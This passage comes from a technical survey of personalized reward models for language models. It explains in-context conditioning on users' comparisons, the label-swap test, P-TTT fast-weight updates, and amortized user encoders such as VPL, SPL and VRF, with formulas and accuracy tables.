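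The best evidence on this approach with real users comes from Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They used choices from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two unnamed models. They kept mainly the comparisons on which five language-model judges disagreed, so every method's accuracy is low. Their system tried ten sets of a user's earlier comparisons, adding model-generated reasoning to each comparison, and kept the set that helped the model best predict some of the user's other choices. The table gives accuracy with and without these examples.

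| Model | Chatbot Arena, without → with | PRISM, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.2% → 53.2% | 51.7% → 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7% → 55.1% | 52.8% → 54.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.7% → 62.0% | 54.4% → 57.8% |

The smallest model gained nothing from the examples, and the largest gained 3 to 5 points. The PRISM results are more reliable because their margin of error is just over 1 point, compared with about 4 for Chatbot Arena. On the same PRISM comparisons, GPO, a network trained for this task, scored 55.7% with embeddings from the 70B model, slightly less than the untrained model scored with well-chosen examples.

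Written descriptions were less useful here than in FSPO. The 70B model scored about 54% on both datasets when it received a description of the user without examples, no better than with no information about the user. One difference is that FSPO trained its model to write and use descriptions, while Ryan and colleagues only optimized the instructions for writing them.

Results for older models were even worse. Zhao and colleagues found that Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 13B predicted American groups' opinions less accurately with examples in the input than without them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and current models are far more capable. Among the three Llama models, examples helped the more capable ones more. If that trend continues, examples should help current models more still.

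### The label-swap test

Adding a user's comparisons to a model's input might improve its predictions even if the model doesn't learn what the user likes. To test for this, Wang and colleagues swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples, left the rest of the text unchanged, and checked whether the model's prediction for a new pair also changed.

Two small language models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, were trained as in-context reward models. For each prediction, they were given four comparisons from a simulated user. To test whether the models had worked out the user's taste, labels were swapped in selected comparisons, but not in all of them, because a fully reversed history might not fit any user in the dataset. A modified history was kept only if at least one simulated user was consistent with it and every such user preferred the other response in the new pair. A model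 that had worked out the user's taste should then always change its prediction. The test counted only predictions that were correct before the swap.

On average across three datasets and both models, the prediction changed in only 14% of cases. The models did use the examples on the training data for UF-P-2, where accuracy was 48% without examples and 97% with them for the smaller model, and 50% and almost 100% for the larger one. These test results show that hardly any of this improvement carried over to new prompts.

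| Dataset | 0.5B model: shared → with examples | 1B model: shared → with examples |
|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 49.9% → 53.3% | 49.9% → 51.9% |
| UF-P-4 | 58.4% → 60.5% | 58.5% → 60.1% |
| PersonalLLM | 48.8% → 51.1% | 50.0% → 56.0% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. Their way of building the data makes this plausible. Without examples, a model cannot do better than about 50% on UF-P-2, even by memorizing the training data. For each training item, Wang and colleagues drew four examples from a fixed pool of 100, which allows about 3.9 million combinations. There are only 7,516 training items, so almost every item has its own combination. If training repeats an item with the same four examples, the model can memorize which answer goes with that combination and ignore the examples' labels, which would not help it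 on a new prompt.

FSPO and GPO make this shortcut harder to learn because both draw a new support set each time training returns to a user. The same prompt then appears with many different sets of examples, while the user's taste stays constant. The label-swap test could measure whether this is enough to make a model use the labels.

Telling the model to use the labels did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues trained and tested the 0.5B model with an instruction that explained what the labels meant and told it to infer the user's tastes from them. On UF-P-2, the share of predictions that changed after a swap rose from 7% to 9%. On UF-P-4 it fell from 21% to 8%, and test accuracy dropped by almost 2 points.

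The swap test is weaker evidence about in-context conditioning in general than the 14% figure suggests. Both models were tiny, and Ryan and colleagues found that examples clearly helped only models with at least 8 billion parameters. The models had also mostly failed to learn the task, so their low response to swapped labels isn't independent of their poor accuracy. Suppose a model follows the labels on 3.5% of UF-P-2 questions and ignores them on the rest, where it is right half the time. It would score 51.8%, and swapping the labels would change 6.8% of its correct predictions. The 0.5B model scored 53.3%, and swapping the labels changed the same share of its correct predictions. The test helps explain the models' poor accuracy, but a model that predicts new users well might respond to labels quite differently.

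The test also records a change only when a different response wins. If a swap cut the reward gap between two responses from 2 to 0.5, the model would have responded strongly to the labels, yet the test would record no change. The test can show that a model makes little use of the labels, but not what the model uses instead. One could test the serial-number explanation by keeping the labels and replacing the example prompts, or by retraining the models with new examples on every pass.

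### The cost of long contexts

Each comparison adds a prompt and two full responses to the input. FSPO's responses average about 250 words, so eight comparisons add at least 4,000 words for a single new question. In a standard transformer, attention computation grows with the square of the input's length. Singh and colleagues kept many of the responses in their training data short so that the examples would fit.

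Wang and colleagues timed reward models with four examples per user. Scoring with the examples in the input took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long as scoring with fast weights, which need no examples in the input. In-context conditioning was still roughly three to six times faster than fine-tuning the model with three gradient steps for each prediction.

A system can avoid reprocessing the labeled examples for each of the user's questions by placing them first in the input and storing the intermediate results, although every new token still has to attend to those results. Singh and colleagues suggest saving the written description and using it in place of the examples, which saves more space but loses whatever the description leaves out. GPO compresses the most, since each labeled response takes up a single token. It was trained on 10 to 100 labeled examples at a time, while the language models in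 the same experiments could fit only 15 or 20 as text.

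## Writing a user's choices into the weights during a forward pass

An in-context reward model receives the labels "chosen" and "rejected" as words in a long text and has to learn how to use them. Wang and colleagues found in a label-swap test that these words had little effect on small models. In September 2026, the group proposed Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), in which the label sets the sign of a change to the weights. The model reads a user's comparisons once, overwrites a few of its matrices, and then scores new responses without the comparisons in its input.

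### Fast weights

Most weights in a network are slow, meaning that training sets them and they stay fixed afterwards. Fast weights change during prediction, in response to the input. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) traces the trainable version to the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed training one network to produce weight changes for another.

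A simple fast-weight matrix stores pairs of vectors, each made up of a key k and a value v. To write a pair, the network adds the outer product vkᵀ to the matrix. The entry in row i and column j of this product is v_i × k_j. To read, the network multiplies the matrix by a new key q. Each stored pair contributes v × (k · q) to the result, so its value is scaled by the similarity of k and q. Irie and Gershman explain that reading from a sum of such writes gives the same output as attention without the softmax, the step that sharpens and normalizes attention's similarity scores.

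In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) made each write to the weights a gradient step on a loss, which is the "test-time training" in P-TTT's name. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) instead uses a separate network to turn a user's profile into add-on weights in one pass, though for the language model and not for a reward model.

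P-TTT overwrites a matrix that language models already have. Each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Two matrices in the MLP expand the token's vector into a longer one, k, and a third, the down-projection W, maps k back to the original length. P-TTT uses W as the fast weights in every sixth layer. This choice comes from *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to help language models cope with long documents without adding untrained layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) had already treated W as a memory. It changed single facts in a language model, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, by adding one outer product to W. The key was the activation k at the last token of the subject's name.

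P-TTT uses the activation at the last token of the response as the key. In these models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last one can reflect the complete prompt and response. The user judged complete responses, and the reward model also computes its score at the last token. An attention mask stops the chosen and rejected responses from attending to each other, so each key reflects only one of them.

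### The update

Let k⁺ and k⁻ be the keys of the chosen and rejected responses. The value v is a learned linear transformation of v_r, the weights that turn the final vector at the last token into a reward. P-TTT pairs the chosen response with +v and the rejected one with −v, using the loss

L(W) = −v · (Wk⁺) + v · (Wk⁻) = −vᵀW(k⁺ − k⁻)

The loss falls as the layer's output for the chosen response moves further along v than its output for the rejected one. The entry of W in row i and column j contributes −v_i W_ij (k⁺_j − k⁻_j), so its derivative is −v_i (k⁺_j − k⁻_j). Together, these derivatives form the matrix −v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ, and a gradient step of size η is

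W ← W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Gradient steps usually require backpropagation because the loss is computed from the network's final output, and the program has to work back through the layers to find each weight's effect on the loss. Here the loss is computed from the layer's own output, and the gradient has a simple formula. The forward pass supplies the two keys, and v is fixed after training, so the program only has to multiply and add.

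The gradient with respect to W does not depend on W, so the order of the comparisons makes no difference, and four steps in a row give the same result as one step on all four together. Every step uses the same v, so the total change is ηvDᵀ, where D is the sum of the key differences. Everything P-TTT keeps about a user therefore fits in one vector, D, per adapted layer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smaller of the two models that Wang and colleagues used, that is about 19,000 numbers, compared with 17 million in the four adapted matrices.

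### Swapping the labels reverses the shift

Suppose that W has a single row and its output is the reward, with v = 1 and η = 0.5. A user's one comparison has the keys k⁺ = (1, 0) and k⁻ = (0, 1), so the update adds 0.5 × (1, −1) = (0.5, −0.5) to W. Two new responses have the keys (0.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.6). Their rewards change as follows:

First response: 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.1 = +0.35

Second response: 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.20

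The margin, the first reward minus the second, rises by 0.55. If the user had made the opposite choice, the update would be (−0.5, 0.5), the rewards would change by −0.35 and +0.20, and the margin would fall by 0.55.

The same reversal holds for any number of comparisons. Write d_i for the key difference k⁺ − k⁻ in comparison i, so that D = d_1 + … + d_m. For new responses with keys k_A and k_B, the margin shifts by

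Δ = v_r · (ηvDᵀ)(k_A − k_B) = η (v_r · v) × (D · (k_A − k_B))

Swapping every label turns each d_i into −d_i and changes nothing else on the right-hand side. D becomes −D, so Δ becomes −Δ.

The proof covers a single transformer block whose output goes straight into the reward. P-TTT adapts several layers, and a change in an early layer passes through the nonlinear steps of later layers, so the reversal in the full network is only approximate.

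With −v in place of v, each comparison would push the rewards away from the user's taste, but swapping the labels would still reverse the push exactly. Only training makes v point the right way. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) retrained related networks with gradient ascent instead of descent on the fast-weight loss. Performance hardly changed, because the learned values compensated for the change of sign. A second theorem by Wang and colleagues does address direction. It states that a new response gains reward if its key resembles that of a chosen response, assuming that v equals v_r and that the effects of all the other stored keys cancel out.

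### One inner step on a simpler loss

P-TTT has the same two loops as the MAML of Finn and colleagues, but each loop uses a different kind of loss. The outer loop still lowers the Bradley–Terry loss on the query set. The inner loop takes its step on the linear loss above, which has no minimum, so further steps would keep lowering it.

A Bradley–Terry step is larger when the user's choice was more surprising, whereas P-TTT moves W by the same amount whether or not the model already predicted the choice. Starting from equal rewards, a Bradley–Terry step of size 1 would make the same update as P-TTT in the example. If the user made three more comparisons with the same keys, P-TTT's shift would grow from 0.55 to 2.2. Four Bradley–Terry steps would produce a total shift of only about 1.2, because each step makes the same choice less surprising. P-TTT may therefore overcount comparisons that repeat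 the same information. Irie and Gershman report that a rule that first subtracts what the memory already holds has consistently outperformed plain addition on tasks such as language modeling and game playing. Wang and colleagues did not try such a rule on preferences.

In exchange, the outer loop becomes simpler. The inner loss is linear in W, so its second derivatives with respect to W are zero, and the factor I − αH from MAML is the identity matrix. The outer loop still sends gradients through the keys and v, which teaches the rest of the network to produce keys that make one choice informative about another. Training adjusts all the model's weights.

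Fast weights seem to need this preparation. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) removed the attention layers from a small language model, so it could remember earlier text only through weight updates. The updates barely helped a model trained without them, but when an outer loop had trained the starting weights for them, the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

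Tandon and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one that uses a separate loss in each layer. Theirs uses the real prediction loss in the inner loop, which requires backpropagation through the last quarter of the layers at prediction time. In a language model with 760 million parameters, it lowered the test loss by 0.022 compared with having no fast weights, while the earlier method lowered it by 0.009. The two methods also differed in other ways, but P-TTT probably loses some accuracy by avoiding backpropagation.

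### Why some predictions do not flip

In the label-swap test, P-TTT changed its prediction in 78% of cases on average, against 14% for the in-context models. A rate below 100% is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only the shift Δ. The prediction depends on M0 + Δ, where M0 is the margin before adaptation. Swapping all the labels gives M0 − Δ, so the winner changes only if Δ is larger than M0 in absolute value.

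With the shift of 0.55 from the example, if M0 is 0.2, the margin is 0.75 with the user's labels and −0.35 with swapped ones, so the prediction flips. If M0 is 0.8, the margins are 1.35 and 0.25, so the model predicts the first response both times. Each failure to flip is a mistake in this test because the swapped labels always imply the opposite choice, although it would be sensible if the first response were better for everyone.

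In many cases, the test also swaps only some of the labels. Suppose four comparisons contribute 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.05 to the shift of 0.55. Swapping only the first label changes the shift to −0.05, and even a shared margin of 0.1 would outweigh this negative shift.

The test counts only predictions that were correct before the swap, so a high flip rate does not imply high accuracy. P-TTT's accuracy averaged 67% over the same three datasets and two models.

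### What the accuracy depends on

Wang and colleagues changed two parts of the method separately, using the 0.5B model.

| Version | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |
| Fast weights written and used at every token | 59.5% | 50.2% | 53.7% |
| Language-modeling loss in the inner loop | 50.1% | 58.2% | about 50% |
| Shared reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |

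The clearest evidence that P-TTT uses the labels comes from UF-P-2, where a model that ignored users' choices would score about 50%. P-TTT scores 25 points higher, and that gain must come from adaptation. Nobody yet knows whether MRM's small gain on PRISM does too.

With the language-modeling loss from Feng and colleagues, the weights store information about upcoming words. This helps a language model continue a text, but the loss treats chosen and rejected responses alike. Accuracy with this loss was about the same as the shared model's, so writing a user's history into the weights does not help by itself.

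The token-level version keeps the signed loss but also writes keys from the middle of sentences, where the response is still incomplete. On UF-P-4 it scored 8 points below the shared model, so badly placed updates can damage what the model already does well. One possible reason is that the updates from hundreds of tokens per response add up to a very large change in W. The experiment changed both where the model writes the fast weights and where it uses them, so it cannot show which change matters more.

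Keeping the comparisons in the input after the update changed accuracy by less than half a point on every dataset. P-TTT can therefore drop them, which is how it saves time.

### Speed and scale

P-TTT took 2.4 to 4.7 seconds to score a batch of 32 samples, depending on the dataset and model. It took a little over half as long as in-context conditioning and was 6.2 to 9.7 times faster than fine-tuning the whole model for three steps.

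The fine-tuning baseline was unusually slow because Wang and colleagues reset the model before every sample, even when consecutive samples came from the same user. A real service could adapt once and reuse the result. Wang and colleagues reported no accuracy for this baseline, and they did not time the method of Cai and colleagues, which should also be fast because its inner step changes only two weights. P-TTT is clearly faster than fine-tuning a whole network for each prediction, but it may not be faster than gradient-based adaptation in general.

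These experiments used only simulated users, each with four comparisons and no inconsistent choices. Real people sometimes choose by mistake, and P-TTT gives a mistaken choice the same weight as any other. If four comparisons would each shift a margin by the same amount, one wrong label halves the total shift.

Both models also had only about a billion parameters or fewer, so P-TTT was compared with in-context conditioning at the sizes where in-context conditioning is weakest. Fast weights also work in larger models. Feng and colleagues used the same matrix in a model with 14 billion parameters, and its score on a test with documents of about 64,000 tokens rose from 67.9% to 70.6%. However, that test measured how well the model finds and uses information in long texts. Models of that size make better use of a user's examples in context, so P-TTT's lead over in-context conditioning could shrink.

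## Encoding a preference history into a user code

An amortized encoder stores information about a user in a user code, z, whereas P-TTT stores it in the model's weights. The reward becomes r(x, y, z), and the weights stay the same for every user.

A developer could find z by starting from some code, measuring the Bradley–Terry loss on the user's support set, and adjusting the code until the loss stops falling. Amortized inference replaces this search with one pass through the encoder. Training the encoder takes a lot of compute, but it happens once, and the encoder is reused for all later users.

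The encoder has to accept any number of comparisons in any order. The usual solution is to run the same small network on each comparison and then pool the results, for instance by averaging, into one vector of fixed length.

### Variational Preference Learning

Poddar and colleagues introduced Variational Preference Learning (VPL) in August 2024. For each comparison in the support set, a two-layer network called the pair encoder combines a language model's embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses into one vector. A self-attention layer then pools these vectors and produces a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each dimension of the code. These define a Gaussian distribution over the codes the user might have.

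To score a response, the system draws a code from this distribution, z = μ + s × ε, where ε is random noise. It appends z to the response's embedding, and another small network outputs the reward. Gradients can pass from the reward through z to μ and s, so the encoder and the reward model learn together.

For each user, training maximizes

E[log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z))] − β × KL(q(z | S), p(z))

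The expectation is the log-probability of the user's choices, averaged over codes drawn from the user's distribution q. The KL divergence measures how far q lies from the prior p, a fixed or learned distribution that is the same for all users. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each dimension adds

½ (μ² + s² − 1 − log s²)

This is zero only if μ = 0 and s = 1. A dimension with μ = 1 and s = 0.5 adds 0.82.

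The penalty comes from a lower bound on the log-likelihood of a user's choices, which the objective equals when β = 1. The exact likelihood is an average over all possible codes and has no usable formula. In practice, β controls how much detail about a user the code can hold.

VPL's best-known language results did not use the penalty. Poddar and colleagues list β = 0 for UF-P and β = 0.0001 for Pets, a simpler dataset. In Pets, two types of simulated user agree that birds are the best pets and rabbits the worst but disagree about cats and dogs. With β = 0, nothing in the objective favors a wide distribution, so the encoder can shrink s until the code is almost deterministic.

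| Dataset | Language model | Shared reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, cats against dogs only | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 100% |
| UF-P-2 | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UF-P-2 | Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| UF-P-4 | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

In the UF-P experiments, every support set came from a fixed pool of 100 comparisons for GPT-2 and only 16 for Llama 2. Because the encoder was trained on the same few comparisons repeatedly, it could learn what each answer revealed about the user's type without learning to interpret comparisons in general. Poddar and colleagues compare the pool to a survey that every new user would answer, and list this as a limitation.

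They also found that, on larger datasets, the encoder learned well only if each query comparison appeared in training with several different support sets (four or eight). This fits the earlier explanation of why small in-context models ignored labels.

VPL tolerated some mistakes by users. When Poddar and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels in the support sets at test time, VPL still beat the shared model. With half the labels flipped, the support set contained no information about the user, and VPL did about as well as the shared model. VPL also did no worse than the shared model when all users had the same taste, scoring 77.2% against 77.0%.

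Other experiments used simulated robots, including one with 100 users who each ranked five places to put a bowl. Different codes can produce rewards on very different scales, which became a problem when training a robot on these rewards. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each reward with the average predicted probability that the user would prefer that state to others in the data. These averages always lie between 0 and 1, and they improved the robots' success rate. Choosing informative questions halved the number a user had to answer. VPL has done less well on real people's choices, with about 58% accuracy on the difficult PRISM comparisons selected by Ryan and colleagues.

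### The neural-process version

Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, built a similar reward model from neural processes, a family of networks that learn to turn a set of observations directly into predictions. Their code is a single vector with no distribution around it:

z = h₂( (1/N) Σ h₁(chosen, rejected) )

The network h₁ processes each of the N comparisons, and h₂ turns the average of its outputs into the user code z. A third network takes z and a response's embedding and outputs the reward.

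Each training step samples a user, a context set (the support set) of 0 to 10 comparisons, and a target set (the query set) of 20. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on the target set, with no penalty on the code. Including empty context sets trains the model to make sensible predictions for users with no preference history. During training, the target set also includes the context comparisons, but the reported accuracies count only unseen comparisons.

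VPL's pooling works for any number of comparisons, and its UF-P-4 experiments used between two and eight. Kobalczyk and colleagues nonetheless say that VPL needs a fixed number, and they describe their own model as a generalization of it. For language data, their neural-process encoder uses self-attention, as VPL does. With VPL's penalty set to zero, the two models differ little.

The neural-process paper is more useful for its analysis of which comparisons identify a user. Suppose half of all users always choose the more helpful response and half the more honest one, and the system sees one comparison. If the two types would choose differently, the choice reveals the user's type. If they would choose the same response, it reveals nothing, and the best possible guess is wrong half the time. When the two scores have correlation ρ and follow a normal distribution, the lowest possible error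 rate is

¼ + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The error is zero at ρ = −1, where the types always disagree. It rises to 25% at ρ = 0 and 50% at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.7, the types disagree on only a quarter of pairs, and the error is about 37%. The trained networks' errors were close to these limits.

Agreement between users also makes training harder. Kobalczyk and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback data in which the two user types disagreed on 50%, 75% or 100% of pairs, then tested them on pairs where the types always disagreed. The model trained with 50% disagreement did significantly worse than the other two. Where users agree, a reward model can predict the choice without a code, so those comparisons give the encoder little to learn from.

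### What a single guess loses

An encoder's code can never fit a user's support set better than the best code a search could find. The difference in fit is called the amortization gap. It arises because one network has to produce codes for all users, and the mapping it learns may not suit a particular user's comparisons.

A simple experiment by Kobalczyk and colleagues shows how much a user's past comparisons can improve accuracy. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. Two equally common types of user both preferred larger numbers up to 0.5, but above 0.5 one type preferred larger numbers and the other smaller ones. The types disagree on half of all random pairs, so the best possible accuracy without information about the user is 75%. One comparison reveals the type half the time, which raises the best possible accuracy to 87.5%, and each further comparison halves the chance that the type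 is still unknown.

| Comparisons from the user | Neural process | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | almost 100% |

The network lost 7 to 9 points with one or three comparisons and about 3 with ten. Some of this loss comes from errors in the reward network rather than the encoder, and from short training, which lasted at most 50 updates. Still, ten comparisons are almost always enough to tell which of the two types a user is, and the network did not make full use of them.

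With real users, fitting the code more closely may not help. A search can overfit five comparisons, whereas an encoder has learned from many people which codes are plausible. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) compares encoders with three methods that fit each new user by gradient descent. The paper's own encoder took 0.6 milliseconds per user, and the fitted methods took 83 to 114. For a million users, the encoder would take 10 minutes and the fitted methods 23 to 32 hours. These times exclude the language model's pass over the comparisons, which every method needs.

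On PRISM, their encoder reached 61.6% for new users, while PAL and LoRe, two of the fitted methods, reached 60.8% and 59.7%. VPL also uses an encoder but scored below both, so the choice of encoder mattered at least as much as the choice between encoding and fitting. The methods also have different reward models, so the results don't isolate the amortization gap. A direct test would hold one trained reward model fixed, take the encoder's code for each new user, and check whether a few gradient steps on that code improve accuracy on the query set.

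### Posterior collapse

In March 2026, Kim and Kim reported a more serious failure of VPL. In many of their runs, the encoder gave every user the same distribution over codes, and the reward model made no use of the code, so it scored responses the same way for all users. This is called posterior collapse, a familiar problem in variational autoencoders, the image and text models from which VPL takes its objective.

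Collapse starts with the reward model, which can learn what most people like from the embedding of the full prompt and response. The code is much less useful at first because the untrained encoder's output is close to noise. VPL's way of adding the code also makes it harder to use. If the reward were a weighted sum, a·e + b·z, where e is the response's embedding and z is the code, b·z would be the same for both responses and cancel in the comparison. The code can affect a prediction only after the reward model's nonlinear layers have learned to combine it with features of the response.

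Now suppose the reward gap does not depend on z. Changing μ or s then has no effect on the predicted choices, so the encoder gets a gradient only from the penalty. That gradient is βμ for the mean and ½β(s² − 1) for the logarithm of the variance, so training moves μ toward 0 and s toward 1 for every user. z is then just noise, and a reward model that used it would make worse predictions. Training therefore removes any remaining dependence on z, after which neither network can improve the objective by changing alone.

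Even a very weak penalty can remove a code that the reward model has already failed to use, because keeping that code does not reduce the prediction loss. Kim and Kim's middle setting was β = 0.000003. If one dimension separated two types of user with means of 3 and −3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the KL divergence would be 4.8 and the penalty only 0.000014. The Bradley–Terry loss for a pure guess is 0.69, so a code that helped even slightly would easily reduce the loss by more than the penalty added.

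Kim and Kim observed this during training. The encoder's means and variances carried some signal at first, then drifted to the prior's values. Replacing the encoder's code with random noise hardly changed the probability the model assigned to users' choices.

There are also signs that a stronger language model makes collapse more likely. On Pets, VPL scored 99.7% with Llama 3.2 3B, but with Llama 3.1 8B the code stopped responding to users' choices. VPL with the larger model still scored 75%, compared with 61% for a shared model, so the collapse can't have been complete in every run.

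The strength of the penalty does not fully explain when the code collapses. On UF-P-2 with the 3B model, VPL's code collapsed at the weakest of three penalty weights, stayed active at the middle one and mostly collapsed at the strongest. Kim and Kim did not test β = 0, the value Poddar and colleagues used on UF-P, and they used a different version of the data. We therefore can't tell whether the original VPL would have failed in the same way.

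### A mirrored user

Kim and Kim looked for a property that separates working encoders from collapsed ones. For each user, they created a made-up opposite user by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every comparison. In collapsed runs, the user and the opposite user got the same code. In a working run on Pets, the opposite user's mean was close to the negative of the original user's mean, while the variances stayed the same.

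Their method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), trains the encoder to have this property. It adds a loss for each user:

½ (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + ½ η (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here ℓ is the log-variance, η = 0.1, and cos is cosine similarity. The loss is zero if the two means point in exactly opposite directions and the two log-variances point in the same direction. P-TTT's formula reverses the update when the labels are swapped, whereas SPL has to learn the reversal.

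The cosine depends on direction and hardly at all on length, so a tiny mean and its mirror image also satisfy the loss. The loss also doesn't make the reward model use the code. Two other parts of SPL address these problems more directly.

One is a normalizing flow, a series of invertible steps that turns a sample from a Gaussian into a sample from a more complicated distribution. Each step multiplies the current code by a scale and adds a shift:

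z_k = shift(z_{k−1}, c_d) + scale(z_{k−1}, c_s) × z_{k−1}

The vectors c_d and c_s come from an extra encoder output c, which the system computes for the user and for the fictitious opposite:

c_d = ½ (c − c_swap), c_s = ½ (c + c_swap)

If c = (3, 1) and c_swap = (−1, 1), then c_d = (2, 0) and c_s = (1, 1). Swapping the labels turns c_d into (−2, 0) and leaves c_s unchanged. The flow uses c_d only for the shift and c_s only for the scale. For example, a one-dimensional code of 0.5 with a scale of 2 and a shift of 1 becomes 2. The opposite user's code of −0.5, with the same scale and a shift of −1, becomes −2, so the two codes are still mirror images. The learned shift and scale need not preserve this symmetry. Kim and Kim prove only that the split gives a smaller upper bound on the error than an ordinary flow does.

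The other part changes how the reward model uses the code. SPL uses z to rescale and shift each number in the embedding, instead of appending z to the embedding. A code can then change how much each feature of a response counts, even if the rest of the reward is a plain weighted sum.

### What SPL improved

To detect collapse, Kim and Kim counted active dimensions, those in which the encoder's mean varies noticeably between users. The table shows accuracy at the middle penalty weight, with the share of active dimensions in brackets.

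| Dataset and model | Shared | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2, 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% (88%) | 63.3% (93%) |
| UF-P-2, 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% (91%) | 63.7% (97%) |
| UF-P-4, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% (0%) | 61.6% (82%) |
| UF-P-4, 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% (0%) | 62.2% (96%) |

On UF-P-4, VPL had no active dimensions with either model at any of the three penalty weights. SPL never collapsed, and its accuracy barely changed with the weight. It took less than 2% more computing time than VPL.

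The UF-P-2 results show that preventing collapse is not enough to make a code useful. VPL had 88% of its dimensions active with the 3B model but was only 0.1 points more accurate than the shared model. An active dimension means only that the encoder's output varies between support sets. That variation could come from the topics of the prompts, which are unrelated to taste in this dataset, or the reward model could simply not use it. SPL's code was about as active and gained 1 point. A better test of a code's usefulness would be to give the reward model another user's code and measure the drop in accuracy.

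Kim and Kim also tested SPL's parts separately on UF-P-4. With the 8B model, adding only the sign-reversal loss to VPL did not stop the code from collapsing, and accuracy was 57.2%. The split flow alone reached 59.1%, and the flow with the new way of conditioning the reward reached 62.1%, almost the same as the full method. The sign-reversal loss mattered more with the 3B model. Adding it to VPL made 46% of the code's dimensions active and raised accuracy by half a point. Removing it from the full method lowered accuracy by 3 points, even though 79% of the dimensions stayed active.

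Replacing the split with an ordinary flow lowered SPL's accuracy by about 2 points with either model. When Kim and Kim flipped a quarter of the labels in UF-P-4, SPL with the 3B model still scored 61.4%, compared with 58.1% without the new conditioning. SPL was less robust to short histories, and its lead over the shared model shrank from 4.5 points to 1.2 when each user supplied only two to four comparisons.

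### Carrying uncertainty into the reward

VPL and SPL produce a distribution over codes, but the reward model receives only one sample from it at a time. Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), which Lee and colleagues released in April 2026, uses the distribution itself. As in Barreto and colleagues' model, the reward is a weighted sum of shared functions, r = Σ w_k φ_k(x, y). VRF calculates the weights w_k, which are positive and add up to 1, from the user's distribution.

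The encoder produces a separate Gaussian for each comparison, with mean μ_i and standard deviation s_i. VRF multiplies these Gaussians together, which gives a new Gaussian with

μ = Σ (μ_i / s_i²) / Σ (1 / s_i²), s² = 1 / Σ (1 / s_i²)

More certain comparisons get more weight, in proportion to the inverse of their variance. If one comparison gives a mean of 1 with variance 0.25 and another gives −1 with variance 1, the combined mean is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6 and the combined variance is 1 / 5 = 0.2.

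The variance would also be 0.2 if both comparisons had given a mean of 1. Under this formula, contradictory comparisons produce the same variance as consistent ones, unless the encoder assigns larger variances to the individual comparisons. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a user with varied preferences gets a wider distribution than a consistent user with the same number of comparisons, so the encoder seems to learn to do this to some extent.

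Each shared function φ_k has its own Gaussian, called a preference basis, in the same space. VRF measures the distance from the user's Gaussian to each basis as the sum of the squared differences in means and in standard deviations, divided by the number of dimensions. A softmax then gives nearer bases larger weights. Suppose there are two bases with means 1 and −1 and equal standard deviations. With a softmax temperature of 1, the user in the example gets weights of 0.92 and 0.08.

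The user's own standard deviation has no effect on these weights because it adds the same amount to both distances, and the softmax depends only on their difference. It would matter only if the bases had different standard deviations.

VRF accounts for uncertainty a second time when it predicts a choice. Suppose the first function gives response A a reward 2 higher than response B, and the second gives it a reward 1 lower. With weights of 0.92 and 0.08, the mean gap m is about 1.75, and the variance v of the gap across the two functions is about 0.69. The predicted probability is

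σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

This gives 83%, compared with 85% if the variance is ignored. For a user with equal weights on both functions, the adjustment lowers the probability from 62% to 59%. The adjustment moves a prediction toward 50% but never past it, so it cannot change which response is predicted to win. It can affect accuracy only through training, where it reduces the influence of comparisons on which the relevant functions disagree.

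VRF also changes the prior. VPL's penalty pulls all user codes toward one Gaussian, while VRF's pulls them toward a mixture of all the bases, and another loss keeps the bases apart. User codes can therefore differ without a large penalty. When Lee and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single standard Gaussian, accuracy for new users fell by 3.7 points on PersonalLLM and 1.3 on PRISM. They did not report active dimensions, so it is unknown how much VRF protects against collapse.

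The main experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and averaged results over five runs. New users supplied 9 comparisons on PersonalLLM, 50 on Reddit TLDR and about 10 on PRISM.

| Method | PersonalLLM, most varied users | Reddit TLDR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
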